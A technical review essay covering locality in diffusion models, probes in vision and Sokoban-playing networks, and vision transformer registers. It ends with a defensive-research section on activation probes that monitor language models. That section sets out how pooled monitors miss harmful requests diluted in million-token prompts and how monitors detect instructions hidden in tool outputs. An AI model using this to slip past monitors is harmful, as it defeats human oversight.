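Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, a network receives a noisy image $z$ and estimates the clean one. If the training images are $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the noise has standard deviation $t$, the estimate with the lowest error on the training data is

$$D(z)=\sum_i p_i\,x_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2}{2t^2}\right),$$

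an average of the training images weighted by how well each matches $z$. A model that learned this formula exactly could only reproduce its training images. Real models produce new ones, so they must depart from the formula in some useful way.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that two properties of convolution, locality and equivariance, are responsible. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input. Equivariance means that the same weights apply everywhere, so the network has no information about the position of a pixel away from the edges. They derived the best estimate under these constraints. It has the same form as the formula above, but it compares only the patch around each pixel with the training data, and that patch can match patches from any location in any training image.

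Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The original formula can generate only those two. With 3-by-3 patches, the constrained version can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Broad black and white stripes qualify, because a black pixel at the edge of a stripe has six black pixels and three white ones in its patch.

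Kamb and Ganguli then compared the images their formula produced with those from trained convolutional networks given the same starting noise. The formula requires no training. For each combination of network and dataset, the better version of the theory had a median $r^2$ (the share of variation in the network's output that the prediction accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.96. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes in pictures of clothes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps of generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment develop without information about how many legs there already are.

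The predictions behind these impressive figures rely on measurements of the trained networks as well as on their architecture. Kamb and Ganguli measured how local each trained network was at every noise level and set the patch size to match. Their theory explains what a network with a given degree of locality will generate, but not why the network has that degree of locality.

The architecture often does not force a network to behave locally. One of the two network types tested, a ResNet, has a receptive field of at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, and in the last steps it used much less than that. The other, a U-Net, can use the whole image in every step, yet it also behaved locally. A publicly available U-Net with attention layers fitted the theory less well, but the median $r^2$ on 100 images was still 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that memorises.

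### Locality without convolution

If convolution caused locality, a diffusion model built on a transformer should behave differently. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared two U-Nets and two transformers trained on the same small photographs. They measured how far each network's estimate was from the memorising formula's. All four networks were close to the formula when the noise was very weak or very strong, and departed from it at intermediate levels by similar amounts and in visibly similar ways.

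Gradients from one of the U-Nets confirmed that it worked locally. In images 32 pixels wide, a 3-by-3-pixel square contained half of the total gradient at a very low noise level. At a noise level a thousand times higher, the square had to be 13 by 13 pixels to contain half.

Niedoba and colleagues explain why a local estimate can often replace a global one. When the noise is weak, a small patch is enough to identify the training image it came from. When the noise is very strong, no training image fits much better than another, so the estimate is close to the overall average whichever pixels the network uses. The rest of the image makes much difference only at intermediate noise levels, which is where the networks make their errors.

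They also built a generator that needs no training and combines estimates from separate patches. On a scale for detecting copied images, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.55 to those of the trained networks, compared with 0.34 for the memorising formula. The outputs had visible flaws. The shapes of the patches came from a trained network's gradients, so the degree of locality is an input to this generator, as it is to Kamb and Ganguli's formula.

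Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the images. Their evidence is that the best linear denoiser, which contains no convolution, has similar local patterns. If $\mu$ is the average training image and $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between pixels, this denoiser is

$$D(z)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+t^2I)^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

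For example, suppose two pixels each have variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbours might, the denoiser estimates the first pixel by giving its noisy value a weight of 0.37 and the second pixel's noisy value a weight of 0.28. If the correlation is 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. The denoiser gives the distant pixel little weight because it carries little information about the first one.

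The same formula, which does not depend on the architecture, also explains why the patches shrink as the noise decreases. If the noise variance in the first case falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04, because the neighbour adds little information about a pixel that is already nearly clean.

Both explanations predict locality for ordinary photographs, so images with unusual correlations are more useful for telling them apart. Lukoianov and colleagues report that on specialised datasets the networks' patterns are drastically different and follow the main directions of variation in the data. A fixed preference for nearby pixels would not produce this. One of Kamb and Ganguli's own results fits the same account. On portraits, where eyes and mouths always appear in about the same places, a version of their theory that gives every pixel access to its location predicted the U-Net better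 than the equivariant version. The U-Net had apparently learned to use location when the data made it useful.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) changed the architecture and the data separately in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. They divided 60,000 portraits into two halves with no images in common and trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each. From the same starting noise, all four models generated similar images, closer to one another than to the nearest training images. The linear denoiser's output was similar too. When Wang and colleagues instead divided the portraits so that the halves had different averages or variances, the models agreed much less. Switching from convolution to attention therefore affected the output much less than changing these statistics did.

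Covariances are only part of the explanation. In Niedoba and colleagues' comparison, a generator based only on the average and covariances had a similarity of 0.34 to the trained networks, no better than the memorising formula, while the patch-based generator had a similarity of 0.55. Lukoianov and colleagues say a denoiser built from their analysis matches trained networks better than earlier hand-designed ones, so combining the right patches with the right statistics may explain more than either alone.

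Architecture also sets a limit that does not depend on the data. In one step, the ResNet can use pixels at most eight places away in each direction, so near the middle of a portrait it has no information about the edges and cannot determine a pixel's position. Kamb and Ganguli found that the faces it generated had less structure than those from the U-Net, which can use the whole image.

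## What single positions reveal in vision and game-playing networks

Near the middle of a portrait, that ResNet has no information about a pixel's position, so a probe there can't recover the position either. The data-processing inequality makes this limit exact. Let $Y$ be a property of the input, $h_p$ the activation at position $p$, and $X_p$ the part of the input inside that position's receptive field. The network computes $h_p$ from $X_p$ alone, so

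$$I(Y;h_p)\le I(Y;X_p),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. No probe at $p$, however complex, can predict $Y$ better than the best possible guess from $X_p$.

Suppose each end of a five-position row independently holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, the middle three positions hold 0, and a probe at the center must tell whether exactly one end holds a 1. After one three-position convolution, no information from the ends has reached the center, so the probe can only guess. After two convolutions with all weights equal to 1, the center holds the sum of the two ends. That sum determines the answer, but a linear probe is still right in at most 75% of cases, because the answer is "yes" for a sum of 1 and "no" for both 0 and 2. The inequality therefore gives only an upper limit on the probe's accuracy, which a linear probe may not reach.

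Each mixing layer can increase how much of the input influences a single position. Even a network that only mixes neighbouring positions can therefore put a global result at a single position, if it has enough layers and learns to do so.

### Decoding a plan from one square

The clearest example is an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban on a board of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied its network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has nearly the same design as the one Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024. It has three 3-by-3 convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times per move. Each run is called a tick. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure, and it solves 97.3% of new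 levels of the kind it trained on.

For every square, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on how the agent plays the rest of the level, which in turn depends on walls, boxes and targets all over the board.

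Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on about 107,000 moments of play. A 1-by-1 probe takes only the 32 activations at a given square, and a 3-by-3 probe takes the activations at the nine squares centered on it. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board. The agent never visits most squares again, so the answer "never" would be right most of the time. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses for each answer and weights all five answers equally. The scores below are averages of their published figures for each answer.

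| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 3, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The score for one raw square is probably close to the best any probe could do from that square alone. The raw board gives each of a square's seven possible states its own input, so a linear probe can learn a separate answer for every state. The much higher scores from the activations must therefore come from information about other squares or earlier moves. A nonlinear probe could score higher on the raw 3-by-3 patch, because a linear probe can't represent every rule that involves nine squares.

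Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square, because enlarging the patch helped the probes on activations far less than it helped the probes on the raw board. Patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 gave the same result. Still, in the last layer, the larger patch closes about half of the gap between the box probe's score and a perfect one. Some of this gain may come from redundancy, because a box pushed off one square lands on the next, so the plan for one square is evidence about its neighbours.

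Giving a probe access to more positions does not always help. Bush and colleagues also trained linear probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the 1-by-1 probes but did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The agent seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time. Finding its fifth move from now would require following the plan from square to square, which a linear probe can't do.

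### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one and tried to make the agent take the long one. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$, they changed the activation at a square to

$$h_p'=h_p+w_k .$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" to the short route at every step, and the vector for the desired direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had set off.

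| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors worked far better than random vectors of similar size, so the agent uses what the probes decode. However, interventions did not work best in the layer where the probes were most accurate. The box probe was most accurate in layer 2, but changing the box's route worked best in layer 3. In a version of the agent with nine layers and one tick, interventions on the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

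Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a very similar agent and found weaker effects on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probes used one square's activations from all three layers to predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations at a box's current square redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases on average. The success rate rose to 83% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. For the agent's own direction, the rates were 7% and 21%.

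They suspect that some interventions failed because they changed the activations at only one square, leaving the old plan in the activations at other squares. Bush and colleagues instead changed a whole route, in their own, simpler levels. A probe can read one step of the plan from one square, but changing the agent's behaviour may require changing several squares together.

### How far information travels in one move

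Each layer of Bush and colleagues' network can carry information one square in any direction, including diagonally. The three layers run three times per move, so they can carry it nine squares, and the convolution that first processes the board adds one more. After the third run, activations in the first, second and third layers can depend on squares up to 8, 9 and 10 away, respectively. Opposite corners of the board are seven squares apart, so every activation that the probes used could depend on the whole board, even without the agents' global pooling.

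The planning itself was slower than the convolutions allowed. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box and its target lie at the far end of a corridor, with a second target at the entrance. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Before the agent's first move, they gave it extra steps in which it could compute but not act. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 long, and three when it was 14 long. It therefore needed about one more step for every four squares of corridor, although the convolutions could have carried information nine squares in that time.

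The decoded plans suggest that the agent used the extra steps to plan backwards from the far end of the corridor and that, once this path reached the entrance, it dropped its plan to push the nearest box there. In ordinary levels too, the single-square probes became more accurate over 15 extra ticks.

Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent without memory or pooling, built from 24 residual blocks of two convolutions each. With 3-by-3 kernels, each activation could depend on the whole board after four blocks. The single-square probes kept improving until about the tenth block for boxes and the sixteenth for the agent's movements, then became less accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out how to move the boxes and then how the agent has to move. Here too, the network needed more layers to compute the plan than to bring the relevant information together.

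### How the plan spreads across the board

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains why single squares are so informative in the agent from 2024. It examined all 96 channels in the agent's three layers and found that 59 store planned movements. A high activation in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right.

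The network's kernels extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Separate kernels with smaller weights handle turns, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

One square can also hold more than one plan. If two boxes will cross it in different directions, the network keeps the later movement in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed.

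To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

Among the other channels, four contain the agent's next action at the square where the agent stands. Another four use pooling to copy that action to every square on the board. Each square's vector therefore contains both the plan for that square and the agent's next action, so a probe in the farthest corner could recover the next move even if it has nothing to do with that corner. Changing the pooled channels made the agent take a different action chosen by the experimenters in 99.7% of cases, the highest rate for any group of channels.

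### A maze where single squares are less informative

Sokoban suits this square-by-square arrangement because what happens on a square depends mainly on its neighbours. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's direction that had worked in Sokoban decoded little in Mini PacMan, but it did better when they limited it to the next 16 moves.

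A 1-by-1 probe predicted well whether the agent would visit a square in that time, and a 3-by-3 probe was hardly more accurate. The 3-by-3 probe was much better than the 1-by-1 probe at predicting the direction of the visit. Bush and colleagues are unsure how to interpret this. The network may spread its representation of the direction over neighbouring squares, or it may represent only the visits, in which case the larger probe could predict the direction from which of the neighbouring squares the agent will visit.

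The probes may also have used unsuitable labels. The Mini PacMan agent often planned towards a particular object, such as an edible ghost, rather than for a fixed number of moves, and it revised large parts of its plan along the way, so a label based on 16 moves would match its plan only roughly. A low score at one square could therefore reflect this mismatch rather than the absence of a plan.

There is evidence of looking ahead in transformers as well as convolutional networks. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found it in Leela, a chess-playing transformer, although Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network with attention does not need to extend a plan one square at a time, so there is less reason to expect information about a move to stay near the squares it involves.

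### Image patches that stay local

In the vision transformers Raghu and colleagues probed, single patches predicted the image's class well only when the network averaged all positions instead of using a CLS token. Single positions in the upper layers of a ResNet-50, which also averages its positions before classifying, predicted the class well too.

They also compared each position in the last block with every input patch, by measuring whether the same pairs of images were similar in both. In the transformer with a CLS token, positions away from the edge matched their own patch best. In the transformer that averages, and in the ResNet, the match was spread much more widely. The ResNet therefore had global content at single positions even though it mixes only locally, while the CLS transformer kept local content there despite its global mixing. In this small comparison, the final classification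 step predicted what a position contains better than the type of mixing did.

The residual connections suggest how the CLS network keeps its patches local. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the vector each residual connection carries with the size of what the layer adds to it. In the first half of the network, the layers changed the CLS vector little and the patch vectors a lot. In the second half, they did the reverse. The CLS token therefore takes in most of its information late, from patches that no longer change much.

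These probes were trained on only ten labelled images per class, so they measured information that is easy to extract. A probe with more training data might extract more information from the same patches.

### Patches that lose their own content

A few patches in some vision transformers do not stay local. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined the largest version of DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, and found that about 2.4% of its patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They were mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds, where a patch looks much like its neighbours and adds little information.

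Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches, separately for outliers and ordinary patches.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's place in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | Not applicable |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

It was also harder to reconstruct a patch's own pixels from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network recognises redundant patches, discards much of their content, and uses their positions to store information about the whole image. A classifier can therefore identify the aircraft better from an outlier in a patch of empty sky than from an ordinary patch.

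The remedy was to train networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The outliers then disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but the main experiments used four. ImageNet accuracy for DINOv2 rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, while a method that finds objects from the patch vectors improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. The benefit depends on the network, since the same object-finding method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

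*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the class probes on six networks. It counted the longest 2% of vectors in each as outliers, so every network has outliers by definition.

| Network | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
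| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The difference nearly vanishes in the small DINOv2, which has no unusually long vectors and serves as a control. The first three networks, including two of moderate size, confirm Darcet and colleagues' finding. Swin and PVT, which reduce image resolution in stages, do not follow the pattern. In PVT, the outliers were less useful for predicting the class but revealed their own position with 100% accuracy. That score would also result if the longest vectors always appeared in the same place, so it may not mean that they specialise in storing location.

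Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested whether registers contain anything that the other tokens lack. Adding the registers to a classifier that already used the CLS token and the average patch changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all three sizes of DINOv2. The global information in the registers may therefore largely duplicate what is in the CLS token.

### Moving the outliers

If where a network stores information is partly arbitrary, it should be possible to change the location without harming the network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) did this in networks trained without registers, as described in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers, which are unusually long vectors, to fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward layer. Feed-forward layers process each patch separately, so the unusual length arises at the patch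 itself, while any information about the rest of the image has to arrive through attention.

Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of each such neuron to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared at the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Copying the activations to an extra, untrained token removed the outliers from the image.

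In DINOv2, a probe on this extra token identified the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original outliers. Probes on a patch in the centre of the image and on the CLS token scored 73.3% and 85.6%, respectively. In OpenCLIP, moving the outliers to the extra token left accuracy unchanged, whereas completely suppressing the neurons lowered it by about 20%. The network evidently depends on having these activations somewhere, but not in any particular part of the image.

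Moving outliers can also hide part of an image. A written word in a photograph can make OpenCLIP misidentify what the photograph shows. Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the word, which made the network lose the local content there and improved its robustness to this kind of attack by 43%.

### Maps of probe scores

These results affect how to interpret a map of probe scores at every position. Such a map shows where in the network a probe can read the information, which may be far from the part of the input it came from. Given Darcet and colleagues' figures, a map of scores from a probe for aircraft type could show high scores on a few patches of sky and mostly low scores on the aircraft. In Sokoban, however, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plan as arrows on the board, and their interventions gave them good reason to interpret each arrow as describing its own square.

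Averaging over positions hides the few patches that contain a lot of information about the aircraft. If the aircraft can be identified with 79.1% accuracy from 2.4% of patches and with 17.1% accuracy from the rest, the average is 18.6%. Someone who looked only at the average, or sampled a few patches, would conclude that single patches contain little information about the aircraft, which would be wrong for six of the 256 patches on a 16-by-16 grid.

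Comparing inputs that differ only outside the probed patch, as with the paired boards, can reveal when the patch's activation depends on distant parts of the input. In the Sokoban channels that copy the next action to every square, for example, moving a box near the agent could change the activation in an empty corner.

Registers make maps of the patches cleaner, but they may also separate the final answer from the patches it came from. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the CLS token can then take global information from the registers instead of directly from the patches. A map of the CLS token's attention to the patches would not show that route. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a network that processes several images together and uses registers to exchange information between them. A register attached to one image can then contain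 information about the whole sequence.

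## Probes as monitors of language models on long inputs

A monitor flags a language model's inputs or outputs of a given kind, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, while the model is in use. A second language model can do this by reading every conversation, but that may double the cost. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Google now uses such probes with its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe has to produce a single classification for a text that may contain a million tokens, of which perhaps 20 matter. Averaging over image patches could hide the few that identified an aircraft, and the same problem is far more severe with a text this long.

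### Scoring each token and pooling the scores

Texts differ in length, but a linear probe takes a fixed number of inputs. Most monitors therefore give every token its own score,

$$s_j=w\cdot h_j+b,$$

and then pool the $n$ scores into one. This lets the monitor update its verdict as the text grows. It also shows which tokens raised the score, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the separate scores to draw such maps. These are the common ways to pool:

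| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_j s_j$ |
| Moving average | $\max_j m_j$, with $m_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$ and $m_0=0$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Rolling window of $k$ tokens | $\max_t \frac1k\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t}s_j$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}(v\cdot h_j)\,\big/\,\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}$ |

In attention pooling, the probe learns a query vector $q$, which sets each token's weight, and a vector $v$, which determines what the token contributes. Larger versions sum the outputs of several such pairs, called heads. Kramár and colleagues point out that the computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. Because the query is the same for every token, the monitor only has to keep running totals of the weighted average's numerator and denominator.

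Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, pool the activation vectors first and then classify the result. For a linear probe with mean pooling, classifying before pooling would give the same result. With max pooling, the order matters because the largest value of each entry can come from a different token, so the pooled vector may not match the activation vector of any token in the text.

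### Twenty tokens in a million

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 consecutive tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the pooled score is positive. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{20\times10-80\times1}{100}=+1.2 .$$

In a prompt of a million tokens, the same request leaves the mean at −0.9998. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because if the other scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their mean varies by about 0.001 by chance, while the request shifts it by only 0.00022.

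Attention pooling can suffer from the same dilution. Suppose $q\cdot h_j$ is 5 higher for the tokens of the request than for the rest, so each gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of a token outside the request. Together, the request's tokens get 97% of the weight in the short prompt but only 0.3% in the long one.

| Pooling | 100 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.2 | −0.9998 |
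| Attention | +9.7 | −0.97 |
| Rolling window of 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Maximum | +10 | +10 |

The difference would have to be 10.8 instead of 5 to give the request half of the weight in the long prompt. The required difference grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Training on short prompts is unlikely to produce such a large difference, since a difference of 5 already puts nearly all the weight on the request in those prompts.

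The maximum does not dilute anything, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold once in a million times, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 900,000 does so is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000}\approx1-e^{-0.9}\approx59\%.$$

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the rate is 0.1%. Keeping it at 1% for the long prompt would require a per-token error rate of about one in 90 million.

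Assuming that errors on different tokens are independent is pessimistic, because neighbouring tokens often have similar scores. If harmless tokens crossed the threshold only in whole blocks of 100, the false-alarm rate for the long prompt would be about 0.9%. The actual rate therefore depends on how the errors cluster, and a test on short prompts provides little information about that.

A rolling window is a compromise. A single odd token can't raise the average of ten by much, but the window has to be short enough for the request to fill it. With a window of 40 tokens, the pooled score in the example would fall to +4.5. The moving average gives less protection against stray tokens. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value Kramár and colleagues use, the latest token has half the weight, so one token at +10 among tokens at −1 also produces a score of +4.5.

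### What separate scores cannot detect

So far, the evidence has been in one place. Now let $A$ and $B$ be two facts stated far apart, such as whether the first page of a contract permits resale and whether the last page does. The contract contradicts itself if exactly one of them holds. Suppose the tokens near each statement reflect only that statement, and the remaining tokens reflect neither. With 1 for a fact that holds and 0 for one that does not, the mean has the form $f(A,B)=a(A)+b(B)+c$, and therefore

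$$f(1,0)+f(0,1)=f(0,0)+f(1,1).$$

A threshold $\tau$ can detect the contradiction only if both terms on the left exceed $\tau$ and neither term on the right does. The left side would then be larger than the right, which is impossible.

The four bar figures rule out detecting connectedness by a vote over local detectors for the same reason. The argument also covers attention pooling with one head, because the pooled score exceeds $\tau$ exactly when

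$$\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}\,(v\cdot h_j-\tau)>0,$$

which is again a sum of separate contributions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also use covariance pooling, which averages products of activations. Each product combines numbers from a single position, so a linear classifier on the result is subject to the same limit. They argue that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. This is true of evidence that adds up, but not of a contradiction between two places.

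A maximum can't detect the contradiction either. Suppose the alarm stays silent when neither fact holds. To catch every contradictory case, it must sound when either fact holds alone, but then it also sounds when both hold. A maximum can't even handle the simpler task of sounding only when both facts hold, because whichever token exceeds the threshold in that case would also exceed it with its own fact alone. A mean can do this simpler task by adding two moderate contributions.

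The proof does not extend to probes with several heads. One head could output twice the maximum of $A$ and $B$, and two others could subtract $A$ and $B$, so that the total is 1 if exactly one fact holds and 0 otherwise. But the probe would have to learn this particular combination in training. A general-purpose monitor with simple pooling depends on the model having already combined the facts at some position. If the vector at a later token encodes that the contract contradicts itself, a high score at that token is enough for the monitor to detect the contradiction.

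### Where the combination can appear

The causal mask prevents a model from combining two statements before it reaches the second. If the second statement is at token 500,000, a probe on the first 499,999 positions, however complex, can predict whether the two agree only from the text up to that point. Later text also doesn't change an earlier token's activations, so it can't change the monitor's score for that token.

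*Follow the Features* (2026) reads the last token because only that token can attend to the whole text. Even so, the model may not have compared two clauses in the text, because training on next-token prediction encourages it to do so only if the result affects what it is likely to write. In a hybrid model, the probe's layer also matters, because activations from before the first full-attention layer contain only what the local or fixed-state layers have passed on.

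A monitor can also use the model itself to make the comparison. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) append a question to the finished conversation and activate a small set of extra weights only from that point on. The model then answers yes or no while attending to everything it has stored about the conversation. It can therefore combine distant facts when it answers, instead of relying on whatever combinations it had already computed.

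Oldfield and colleagues tested whether such monitors could detect when a hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. On the task with hints, the monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The inputs were short anecdotes, and the study did not compare these monitors with pooled probes, so the monitors' advantage on long inputs is plausible but untested.

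Another option is to forward a prompt to a separate language model when the probe's score is uncertain. When Kramár and colleagues forwarded about 8% of prompts, the combined error was lower than either monitor's alone, though the error bars were wide. The second model can combine facts that the probe scored separately, but only in the uncertain prompts it receives.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts of 900,000 tokens

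Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer halfway through the network. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on a separate set of short prompts. They also used those short prompts to choose the alarm threshold, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses.

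The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by combining a short request with the contents of several code repositories. A harmful request could come first, last or just before the final repository. The harmless prompts combined ordinary coding questions with code in a similar way.

The selected probe passes each activation vector through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and takes the maximum over all windows. The table compares it with other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompts and classified them.

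| Monitor | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
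| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The results fit the two constructed examples. Probes that average over the whole prompt missed nearly all the long attacks but rarely raised false alarms. Probes that take the maximum over single tokens, or something close to it, found nearly all the attacks but raised many false alarms. The paper's explanation partly conflicts with its own table. According to the paper, attention pooling triggers too often on long prompts, but the table shows that the attention probe raised no false alarms on them and instead missed attacks.

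The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate on long attacks also depends on how heavily misses are weighted against false alarms in choosing thresholds. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight, the probe's miss rate on long attacks rose to 9.96% and its false alarm rate fell to 0.37%. The attention probe missed 92.21% with that weighting, so the large difference between the designs remained.

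Small differences between the better probes mean little. Most of the published miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the 3.03% rate corresponds to seven missed prompts and the 1.73% rate to four. One variant of the rolling probe, which takes the maximum over single tokens at test time, had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe, but the researchers preferred the selected one because its results varied less between random starts.

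An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also produced a final design that uses max pooling. It missed 4.76% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of the harmless long prompts. This is weaker evidence that a design can carry over from short prompts to long ones, because the search used some long prompts to select designs.

Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34% without changing the pooling formula. Attention pooling can therefore handle long prompts if the probe learns suitable weights, as the example with the widening difference suggests. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations did not fit into the accelerators' memory. Even in a much smaller model, where each token's activation vector might have 4,096 16-bit numbers, one layer's activations for a million-token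 prompt would take up 8.2 gigabytes.

### Pooling, shifted activations or missing integration

A monitor could fail on long prompts for three reasons. Pooling may dilute a good score, the activations may differ too much from those in short prompts for the probe to score them correctly, or the model may fail to combine the relevant facts. Kramár and colleagues did not design their tests to separate these causes, but some of their comparisons help to do so.

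The moving-average probe is a linear probe trained with mean pooling, and only the pooling changes at test time. This change reduced misses from 99.13% to 1.73%, and the corresponding change to the attention probe reduced them from 87.88% to zero. Most of the long attacks must therefore still have contained tokens that scored high enough to be detected, so dilution was probably the main cause of the misses.

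The false alarms are harder to explain. The maximum flags 43.97% of the harmless long prompts, perhaps because each one offers 900,000 chances of an error. Another possible reason is that tokens deep in a long prompt have unusual activations and score higher than they would in a short one. Measuring the rate of high-scoring tokens at different depths would distinguish the two explanations. A rate that rises with depth would suggest that the activations shift, while a constant rate would suggest chance.

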